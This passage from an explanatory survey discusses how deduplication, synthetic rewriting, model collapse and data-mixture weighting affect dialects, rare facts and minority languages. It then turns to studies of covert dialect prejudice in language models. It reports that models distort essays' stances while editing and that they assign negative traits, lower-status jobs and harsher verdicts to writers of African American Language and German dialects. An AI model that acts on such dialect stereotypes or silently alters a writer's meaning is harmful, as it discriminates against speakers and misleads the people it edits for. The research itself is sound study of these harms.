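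Losing duplicate text probably matters less for learning a language or dialect, which depends more on variety, as the image experiment with Telugu captions suggests. Near-duplicate removal also doesn't change how often a fact appears if people state it in their own words, as when nine people each describe the same soup.

### What developers have measured

Lee and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 13.6 percent of documents in a news corpus, 3.0 percent in C4 and 0.4 percent in English Wikipedia. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on different sites, while much of the duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated and differed only in details such as names and dates. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without duplicates. After one pass through the data, the model trained with duplicates copied 1.9 percent of the tokens it wrote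 without a prompt from long passages in the training data, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the models trained without duplicates. The models trained without duplicates generally predicted new text as well or better.

Apart from these observations about the duplicates, Lee and colleagues did not focus on what kinds of text deduplication removes or investigate possible harms. They point out that some tasks need memorized facts, and that removing a repeated passage can remove the attribution of a quotation. They also state that their work addresses text that is over-represented in a corpus, not under-represented groups.

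More deduplication is not always better, even on ordinary benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in FineWeb, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result hardly improved. To find out why, they took one crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had survived and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated within the crawl. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

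Unique text is therefore often junk, and the first case in the table may be rare on the real web. Deduplicating across crawls gives more weight to any text that nobody copied or kept online, including spam and any local writing.

Penedo and colleagues got better results when they deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing enormous clusters of duplicates, and that removing small ones can do harm. Their method can keep 60 copies of a page that appears unchanged in 60 crawls, but at most three of a blog post that disappears after three crawls. This may give established websites more weight than personal ones, but the benchmarks they used, such as MMLU, would hardly detect it.

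*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, describes a compromise. Its developers deduplicated each language across all crawls but recorded how many documents were in each cluster of duplicates, so they could later repeat some documents based on those counts. This step, which they call "rehydration," helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

Developers have strong reasons to remove duplicates. Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models and estimated from extrapolated curves that exact deduplication cut the computation needed to reach a given loss about a hundredfold, though it removed only 17 percent of the data.

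There is little direct evidence on dialects and viewpoints in text. None of these experiments tested whether deduplication changes a model's performance on a minority dialect or the opinions it expresses. Because some of the AAL in C4 overlaps with hip-hop lyrics, AAL may resemble the second case in the table. But Deas and colleagues counted overlaps as short as eight tokens, which is far too short to make two documents duplicates.

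### Fairness losses in image models

The best evidence of harm to particular groups comes from image models. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used SemDeDup to remove half of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. A model trained on the remaining half did almost as well on standard tests as one trained on the full collection.

The researchers then compared how often the models recognized 52 occupations and other roles in photos of different groups of people. The table gives the difference in recognition rates between two groups, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

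| Groups compared | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Masculine and feminine, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

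SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, had mixed effects on skin tone, and slightly narrowed the age gaps. Slyman and colleagues propose a correction, FairDeDup, that changes only which duplicate is kept. They wrote short descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each set of duplicates in a cluster, the program finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the duplicate that matches that description best.

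This reduced most of the gaps compared with SemDeDup, but the gap between middle-aged and younger people grew. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test on labeled photos, women and other people not labeled masculine made up 32.9 percent of the images before deduplication, 31.9 percent after SemDeDup and 32.3 percent after FairDeDup.

A version for text would need embeddings that capture dialect as well as meaning. Someone would also have to list the communities worth protecting, and any community left off the list would get no help.

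### What happens to dialect when a model rewrites a page

Rewriting turns messy web text into clean prose, so developers can use pages they might otherwise discard. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, describes WRAP, a method that paraphrases pages in styles such as encyclopedic or question-and-answer, then mixes the results with the originals. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares eight existing rewriting prompts with four new teaching formats. Most studies of rewriting use English text and English-centered benchmarks.

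A prompt to rewrite text in an encyclopedia style leaves almost no room for dialect. Other prompts leave more, but the evidence on whether models keep dialect is indirect, because most of it comes from models answering or continuing a text. Rewriting usually requires a post-trained model, and post-training moves models toward standard English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how often OLMo-2-7B adopted features of a user's English. For British spelling, the rate was 0.171 in the base model and 0.058 after the post-training stage that teaches a model which of two answers to prefer. For features of African American Language (AAL), the rate was only 0.022 in the base model and close to zero after the first stage of post-training.

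*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six post-trained models the beginnings of real tweets in African American Language and two possible continuations. All six tended to prefer the one in standard English. This preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody," a phrase that also occurs in the example post about Sunday dinner. A model asked to tidy up that post would probably replace it.

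Models can write dialect when asked, but imperfectly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they tended to underuse the grammatical features of African American Language (AAL), and that their text often contained stereotypes about African Americans. Machine-written AAL would therefore be a poor substitute for the human text that rewriting removes.

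Training a rewriting model to be faithful may limit the damage. *RePro* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning and reports that its model preserves a page's style, structure and genre. This claim is based on reading examples, which is weaker evidence than a count of dialect features before and after rewriting would be.

### Facts that disappear in the rewrite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, directly measured how many facts are preserved in machine rewriting. They applied two rewriting methods to English Wikipedia and checked which facts from each article appeared in any of its rewrites. WRAP preserved 73 percent of the facts, and Nemotron-CC, which uses five prompts, preserved 77 percent. In articles with at least 100 facts, the figures were 61 and 67 percent.

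The researchers read 200 of the missing facts. The rewrites often left out people and places mentioned only in passing, as well as single rows of lists and tables, and they reduced exact dates to years. A rewrite of an article about a region's cooking might keep the famous dish but omit the village where people make a variant of it.

AFCS, the researchers' own method, first extracts individual facts and then has a model write several texts about each one. It preserved 85 percent of the facts. The team continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens from each method and tested it on PopQA, with these results in percent correct:

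| Monthly page views of the subject | Before | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

Training on rewritten text improved the model's answers about obscure subjects, even with the methods that dropped about a quarter of the facts, probably because the model saw the surviving facts many times in different words. But this training added 20 billion tokens on Wikipedia's subjects, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of more training on those subjects. Comparing the methods with each other is more informative, and AFCS did best in every group except the most popular subjects.

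Keeping only half of the facts and writing more questions about each lowered accuracy on PopQA from 27.0 to 24.8 percent. Discarding facts at random had helped the much smaller models that Gu and colleagues trained. The 7-billion-parameter model presumably had enough capacity to learn more of the facts, so it lost more from discarding them than it gained from the extra repetition.

Adding rewrites to the original pages, as WRAP does, keeps every fact in the corpus but changes their relative frequency. If a developer adds four rewrites to each page, each as long as the original, a fact that appears in all four keeps its share of the corpus, while the share of a fact that appears only in the original falls to a fifth of what it was.

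### Changes in stance and certainty

Rewriting can also change what a writer argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction, even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for these cars. In the corrected version, the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The models also often removed colloquial phrases and personal anecdotes.

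In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side. Only 27 people used it heavily, and they did so by choice. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most models, when rewriting scientific and medical text, raised the apparent certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. In medical text, the effect grew with repeated paraphrasing, and larger models were not consistently better. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models shortened arguments by about 5 to 37 percent on average and made their tone more negative.

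These studies all find that rewriting alters arguments, but they don't show that it favors majority opinions. To test that, someone would have to rewrite a corpus with a known balance of opinions and measure the balance again. If rewriting makes every text more neutral, minority and majority opinions might both fade from the corpus.

### Model collapse

Rewriting becomes riskier if models train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. A model first loses the rare parts of the original data. Later, its output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to that data.

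Rare content can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. If a share q of documents mentions a certain soup, and a model writes M documents for its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the soup is:

P(lost) = (1 − q)^M

If a model mentions a particular soup in an average of one per 10,000 documents it writes, there is a 37 percent chance that the soup won't appear in 10,000 new documents, and about a 0.005 percent chance that it won't appear in 100,000. But if the soup does disappear and the next model trains only on this output, no later model can recover it.

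Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on machine-generated text with a 125-million-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. Perplexity on the original test text started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which itself favors common wording. They measured average perplexity and did not check whether particular dialects or facts survived.

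Later work suggests that total collapse is avoidable. According to the theory summarized in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), collapse is inevitable if synthetic text replaces all earlier data in every generation, but models can remain stable if synthetic text accumulates alongside human text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share of the data approaches zero. It also constructs cases where models collapse quickly despite accumulation. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps training stable.

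Overall stability does not guarantee that rare content survives. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things. It identifies eight definitions, one of which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists as the disappearance of rare real data. A model might therefore avoid collapse by the other definitions and still lose its knowledge of the soup. If a developer doubles a corpus by adding synthetic text that never mentions the soup, every human-written recipe remains, but the soup's share of the corpus falls by half.

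Rewriting web pages is also safer than the loop in these experiments, because each rewrite starts from a human page. The danger grows if crawlers collect the rewrites and another model rewrites them. If every round lost a random 23 percent of the facts, about 46 percent would remain after three rounds (0.77³). The real loss would probably be smaller, since the facts that survive the first round tend to be prominent.

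Developers will probably keep using both synthetic and natural text. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing the two gave better results than using either alone, and that the best ratio depended on the scale of training.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse would affect speakers of less documented languages first. Writing and publishing human text takes money and time, while generating text is cheap almost everywhere, so the synthetic share could rise fastest in languages with little human text. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-2 came to favor right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning that began with a politically balanced set of US news.

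The argument is plausible but largely untested. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments use theoretical models, tightly controlled data or well-documented languages. In their preliminary test, they added generated sentences to real ones in several languages and measured how predictable the mixture was for GPT-2. The largest changes were in Swedish and Polish, which are far from the least documented languages. They also describe a dilemma for small communities, which could publish synthetic text in their own language to keep its share of the web from shrinking, but would then leave future models with a smaller proportion of human writing to learn from.

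## What changing the data mixture can and cannot repair

After filtering and deduplication, developers can still make rare text more common by changing the mixture weights. For example, they can give Yoruba a larger share of the training tokens because multilingual corpora usually keep Yoruba pages in their own category. Nigerian English and opposition to the death penalty have no such category, so changing the weights can do much less to increase their share.

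### Temperature sampling

The multilingual web corpus mC4 contains about 92,000 times as many characters of English as of Yoruba, its smallest language. A model trained on languages in those proportions would see almost no Yoruba. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, describe the usual remedy, temperature sampling. It makes each source's weight proportional to its share of the corpus, s, raised to a power below one:

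weight = s^(1/τ) / Σ s^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all sources. At a temperature τ of 1, the weights equal the original shares, and higher temperatures bring the weights closer together.

Suppose three sources make up 94, 5 and 1 percent of a corpus. At a temperature of 2 the power is 0.5, so the developer takes the square root of each share (0.970, 0.224 and 0.100) and divides it by the sum of the roots, 1.293. The new shares are about 75, 17 and 8 percent.

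But the smallest source still contains only 1 percent of the text, so in a run as long as the whole corpus, the model has to train on each document in it about eight times to fill 8 percent of the training tokens. At a temperature of 3.33, the value used for the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5, the smallest source would get 15 percent of the tokens and the model would train on it 15 times. On mC4, with a budget of a trillion tokens, that temperature repeats the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

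### How far repetition goes

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, use a formula for the value of repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, every token counts in full during the first pass. After that:

effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeats lose value. If λ is 0.1, an invented figure, four passes are worth 3.6 passes over new text, eight are worth 6.0, and a hundred are worth 11, after which more passes add practically nothing. The result for four passes roughly matches a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes do almost no harm compared with new text.

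The formula levels off but never falls, but in practice too much repetition can make a model worse. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at a temperature of 3.33 and tracked their error on Yoruba text held out of training. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, which is memorizing the training text at the expense of performance on new text. The middle one overfitted slightly and the largest conspicuously. In a longer run, even the smallest overfitted. A temperature that works in a small trial may therefore be too high for the final model.

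Chung and colleagues propose a method called UniMax, which caps the number of passes. It starts with the smallest language and offers it an equal part of the training budget. If using that part would take more than N passes, the language gets only N passes, and the leftover budget goes to the larger languages. The table applies this to the three sources above, with a cap of four passes:

| Share of the corpus | Share at temperature 2 | Passes | Share with UniMax | Passes |
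|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 75% | 0.8 | 76% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 17% | 3.5 | 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 8% | 7.7 | 4% | 4 |

When the token budget is much smaller than the corpus, UniMax samples languages more evenly. If the run used a tenth as many tokens as the corpus contains, with a cap of one pass over each language's data, the three languages' shares would be 45, 45 and 10 percent.

In the experiments with natural shares, error was much higher on Yoruba than on English, and larger models did little to close the gap. Sampling with UniMax closed it without overfitting, although the gaps are not strictly comparable because each sampling method had its own tokenizer. English made up 47.7 percent of the training text with natural shares and 1 percent with UniMax, yet the English score on a question-answering test was only about 1 percent better with natural shares. But that test supplies a passage containing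 the answer, so it measures reading more than knowledge. A model trained on so much less English might do considerably worse on facts it had to recall.

Temperature sampling and UniMax also depend on correct language labels. An audit that Chung and colleagues cite found that only 40 percent of the documents labeled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and a tenth were not language. Giving such a category more weight also repeats its mislabeled documents.

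### Using small models to choose the weights

Temperature sampling looks only at the size of each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, instead set the weights according to how much a model still has to learn from each source. They first train a small reference model on default weights. Then they train a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the weights to solve:

minimize over models, maximize over weights: Σ wᵢ × (proxy's loss on source i − reference's loss on source i)

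The difference in brackets is the excess loss. The maximization puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss, so the proxy can lower the objective only by reducing that loss. In practice the weights move gradually. At each step the program multiplies each source's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and mixes in a small equal share for every source. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for the large model.

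Subtracting the reference's loss keeps the method from wasting tokens on text nobody could predict. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 4.0 on lists of serial numbers and 2.6 on recipes, while the reference has 3.9 and 2.2. The recipes gain weight because their excess loss is higher (0.4 against 0.1), even though the proxy's loss is higher on the serial numbers.

Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to choose weights for the 22 sources in the Pile, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with those weights. General web text rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, while two large collections of scientific papers together fell from 21 percent to less than 1. The new mixture raised average accuracy on five tests by 6.5 percentage points. It also improved predictions on all 22 sources, even those that had lost weight, so reweighting does not always help one group at the expense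 of another.

Other methods use regression to choose the mixture. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures of 17 Pile sources. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss on general web text from the mixture weights, searched many simulated mixtures for the lowest predicted loss, and averaged the best 100. The predicted ranking of 64 mixtures nearly matched their actual ranking in models with 1 billion parameters (rank correlation 0.97). The random mixtures start from each source's natural share of the tokens, partly so that no source with less than 1 percent gets a large weight. This restriction is sensible because such a source would soon run out of new text, but it also limits what the search can find for small sources.

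*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the data-mixing method behind Olmo 3, a family of open models. The method adds a cap on repetition and minimizes average error on 52 tests of mathematics, programming and question answering. In one experiment with 24 topics, loosening the cap raised the weight of software development and lowered that of literature. Evidently, literature had received part of its share because software pages were in short supply. After a series of updates to the data, the final mixture matched the performance of natural shares in a third of the training steps. None of the 52 tests is meant to measure local knowledge, such as knowledge of a village soup, but a developer would need a strong reason to give up that gain in efficiency.

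### Why the weights miss dialects and viewpoints

All these methods assign weights to labeled sources, and dialects cut across sources. A cook's blog in Nigerian English counts as English web text, in the same category as millions of American pages. The dialect's share of the training text is:

share = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of source i and aᵢ is the dialect's share within it. This sum can never exceed the largest aᵢ. Suppose African American Language (AAL) makes up 0.3 percent of forum posts, 0.1 percent of other web pages and 0.02 percent of news. Even a developer who trained on nothing but forum posts would get only 0.3 percent AAL. If the mixture were 10 percent forums, 60 percent other pages and 30 percent news, doubling the forums at the expense of the other pages would raise AAL's share from 0.096 to 0.116 percent, an increase of about a fifth.

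The same limit applies to viewpoints. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty write for many of the same newspapers and forums, so reweighting those sources hardly changes the balance between the two sides. A developer could give more weight to a source with a known position, such as a campaign group's website, but would also get more of its topics and style.

DoReMi's worst-case objective applies to whole sources, so it does not help a group hidden inside one. Suppose AAL makes up 1 percent of a source and has an excess loss of 0.5, while the rest has 0.05, giving the source an average of 0.0545. DoReMi would upweight a source with an excess loss of 0.08 throughout before this one, although the excess loss on AAL is much higher.

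A separate label would solve that problem, but DoReMi might still treat the dialect much like the serial numbers. If the small reference model learned little of the dialect, its own loss on the dialect is high, so the excess loss is low. Regression-based searches have a similar weakness with rare facts, because tiny models may learn nothing from text that a larger model could learn from, as with Gu and colleagues' biographies.

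Someone would also have to produce the labels. The dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues checked makes so many mistakes that giving more weight to the pages it labels "AAL" would also train the model on more keyword lists. Each new label also costs money, because Chen and colleagues recommend about three small training runs per category. Adding a hundred communities would take roughly 300 more runs.

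### How a group's error depends on its own data

Suppose the labels exist and somebody can collect more text. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss as:

loss = a/n_g^p + b/n^q + c

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The constants a and b measure how much the group depends on its own data and on shared data, and p and q set how fast the loss falls as each kind of data grows. The constant c is the loss that remains however much data there is.

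If a group has 10,000 of 1 million examples, a and b are 10, p and q are 0.5, and c is zero, then the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.01. Another 10,000 examples from the group would lower its loss by about 0.029, while another 990,000 from everyone else would lower it by about 0.003. These figures are invented, but in general, as long as a is not close to zero, a small group's error comes mostly from the shortage of its own data, and other people's data cannot make up for it.

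The formula also predicts that a larger crawl with unchanged proportions would lower every group's loss. The first term would still be larger for the small group, by a ratio that stays constant unless a developer changes the shares. With p at 0.5 and the same a for both groups, the first term for a group with 1 percent of the data would always be about ten times as large as for a group with 94 percent.

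Rolf and colleagues then calculate the shares that minimize the average loss over the whole population. If groups differ only in population size, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). When p is 1, this is a square root, so groups that make up 94, 5 and 1 percent of the population should get 75, 17 and 8 percent of the data, the same shares that temperature sampling gave above. When p is 0.28, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found for training tokens, the smallest group should get about 2.5 percent. Even a developer who cared only about the average user should therefore over-represent small groups. But the calculation starts from shares of the population instead of shares of the web, and it assumes new examples, while temperature sampling repeats old ones.

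The evidence for the formula comes from five datasets, one each of photos, skin lesions, book reviews, online students and census records, not from language models. The formula fitted the overall trends, but its estimated constants were unstable and differed between groups. Giving more weight to a group's existing examples helped most when the group was almost absent, but it helped less than having the right examples from the start, and for book reviews it made predictions worse. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) later found that extra data for a group does not always help that group, and that the effect depends on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation.

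Data from other groups can also make a model worse for a given group, which the formula does not allow for. When Rolf and colleagues left out the largest of the skin studies, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, the model became better at recognizing cancers in images from the remaining studies. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Competition between languages

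Researchers call the same kind of harm between languages interference, or the curse of multilinguality. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models in 252 languages. They kept each target language's own text fixed, added text from ten other languages, and asked how much more or less of its own text would have had the same effect. These are the results for their largest models, which had about 45 million parameters, when the added languages were similar to the target:

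| Target language's own text | Added text | Same effect as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 33% more of its own text |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 22% more of its own text |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 63% less of its own text |

Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped the rarest languages, but the benefit then leveled off. Languages with 10 million tokens of their own did worse when a billion tokens were added, except in the largest models. Well-documented languages always did worse with added text, especially in smaller models. In the smallest, adding a billion tokens hurt them about as much as removing 88 percent of their own text.

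A gain of 33 percent on 1 million tokens is also modest, because a few novels' worth of new text in the language would help as much as 100 million tokens in related languages. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more text in the language itself where possible.

Similar grammar mattered more than shared vocabulary. This is encouraging for dialects, which share most of their grammar with the standard language, but the study grouped dialects under one language instead of testing them separately.

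Longpre and colleagues estimated how much larger a model must be to hold more languages. For K languages, N parameters and D training tokens per language, they fitted:

loss = floor + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^(−0.04)/D^β

The positive exponent means that languages compete for parameters. The negative one means that training on some languages helps the model learn others, so each needs less text. To go from K languages to 4K without performing worse on any of them, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or about a third fewer per language. That takes 3.8 times the computation. Training four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the computation, so a single model saves little in training, but the developer then has one model to run instead of four.

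These figures assume equal amounts of text in every language and ignore repetition. A developer who adds Yoruba to a model of European languages cannot find as much Yoruba text as French, so equal performance would require more than the figures indicate. Longpre and colleagues also found that one language often helps another without being helped in return. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language tested.

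The newest experiments suggest that interference between languages matters less in larger models. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) kept English at 40 percent of the tokens and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion parameters. When the other languages kept their natural shares of the data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, which gives small languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1. The researchers attribute these increases to the poor quality of text in the smallest languages, which temperature sampling repeats most. Introducing the languages in stages did not reduce the interference.

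The stable result with natural shares is better evidence about the languages already in the mixture than about the new ones, which contributed very little text. A different experiment by Foroutan and colleagues better tests whether token counts or shares matter. They held the text in other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60 percent of the total. Performance in the other languages did not get worse, although their share had fallen by more than half. When they fixed the total instead, so that English displaced the other text, loss in the other languages began to rise once English passed about 40 percent. The number of tokens therefore seems to matter more than the share for predicting a language with plenty of text. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for isolated facts, which barely affect average loss.

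In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read text as images, adding languages lowered scores even though each language kept the same data and computation. A larger model recovered the losses and did best on every test. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The paper still reports interference in practice, and its proof concerns how languages line up with one another, while a model also needs capacity for each local fact.

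### Who bears the cost

With a fixed training budget, adding tokens for one group means removing tokens for another. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) finds the mixture with the lowest expected loss, but only after somebody has decided how important each language is, which is not a technical question. Chung and colleagues point out that UniMax comes close to treating every language equally, but that one could instead try to treat every speaker equally. A language with 50,000 speakers does far better when languages are treated equally than when speakers are.

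If developers keep each language's natural share of the data, the model serves speakers of rare languages poorly. If they sample at a high temperature, performance drops in large and medium-sized languages, and the rare ones may still gain little from training on the same pages for the hundredth time. A larger model reduces this tradeoff, but it costs developers more to train and users more to run.

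People who use small models are worst off, because small models have the least capacity for several languages. Users of large models can also be affected, because many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words for it to check. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) warns that this speeds up answers less outside English, so people using other languages may wait much longer for them.

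A change meant to make the mixture fairer can harm speakers of minority dialects. When UniMax cut English from 47.7 to 1 percent of the training text, it presumably cut Nigerian English and AAL in the same proportion. Standard English could withstand the cut because it had more text than the model needed and because training on other languages helped the model learn it. But a fact that appears only on English-language Nigerian blogs would come up about 48 times less often in a training run of the same length. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model would have to be almost 30 times as large to learn it. Nobody has tested whether balancing languages harms dialects, and a benchmark with a single score for English would probably not reveal it.

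## Whether prejudice against dialect speakers shrinks as models grow

A language model can interpret a dialect accurately and still treat its speakers unfairly. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants, including the woman who wrote the post about Sunday cooking in African American Language (AAL). A larger model would probably interpret her post more accurately than a smaller one. But it might still recommend her less often than someone who wrote the same thing in standard English, and a comprehension test would not detect this.

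Researchers distinguish overt prejudice, which appears when a prompt names a group such as Black people, from covert prejudice, which appears when a prompt contains text in the group's dialect but doesn't name the group.

### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings in two varieties and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned this "matched guise" technique into a test for language models:

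1. Take a text in AAL and a version in standard American English with the same meaning.
2. Put each text into the same prompt, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to various adjectives as the next word.
4. For each adjective, divide its probability after the AAL text by its probability after the standard text, take the logarithm, and average over all n pairs of texts.

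score = (1/n) Σ ln [P(adjective | AAL text i) / P(adjective | standard text i)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3 percent after the AAL text and 0.2 percent after the standard one, the score for that pair is ln 1.5, or 0.41. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. The score is relative, so even a high one does not mean the model would usually call the writer lazy.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) with translations into Standard American English, and unpaired tweets from both varieties. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose traits to describe ethnic groups.

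A preprint of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAL: "suspicious," "aggressive," "loud," "rude" and "ignorant." When the prompt named Black people instead, the top adjectives were "passionate," "intelligent," "ambitious," "artistic" and "brilliant." The models' covert associations were more negative than any that the earlier studies had recorded among people, but the comparison is loose because the people in those studies described a named group, while the models completed sentences about the writers of tweets.

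The researchers also replaced the adjectives with jobs and verdicts. The models associated AAL most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to the crime. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants when the tweet was in AAL and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with an AAL tweet and 22.8 percent with a standard English tweet.

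### Size and human feedback in older models

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones, even though they predicted AAL text better. To measure the strength of these stereotypes, they took the average score of the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and subtracted the average score of the other adjectives.

The comparison mixes models from different families. The largest of its four size groups contained only GPT-3.5, which also differed from the smaller models in training data and post-training. It is therefore unclear from this trend how much of the increase came from parameter count alone.

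Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. The strength of overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, while the strength of covert stereotypes went from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference small enough to be chance. Human feedback seems to have widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing the overt kind. There is no good evidence that it made the covert kind worse.

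### Larger and smaller models from the same family

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) gives a better comparison of model sizes. The researchers tested smaller and larger versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, along with a German model and GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations that a native speaker had corrected.

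Each prompt described two writers, either with a sample of their writing or with a label such as "writes in Bavarian dialect." In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the writers, and the researchers calculated:

bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives meant "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five meant "educated," the bias would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A model that assigned adjectives at random would have an average bias of zero.

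In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer, then made a recommendation, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. A stereotypical choice scored 1 and the reverse scored −1.

GPT-5 Mini, the only model of the GPT-5 generation in the study, had the maximum bias of 1.0 for education in the association task when given writing samples. Its score of 0.91 in the decision task means it made the stereotypical choice about 19 times out of 20. Across all models and six traits, bias differed significantly from zero in 113 of 120 cases in the association task and 117 of 120 in the decision task.

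The table shows how often the larger model in a family was more biased. There were 24 comparisons for each entry, of which it counts only the statistically significant ones:

| Task | Writing samples | Dialect named |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 18 of 20 | 14 of 19 |
| Decision | 22 of 22 | 17 of 18 |

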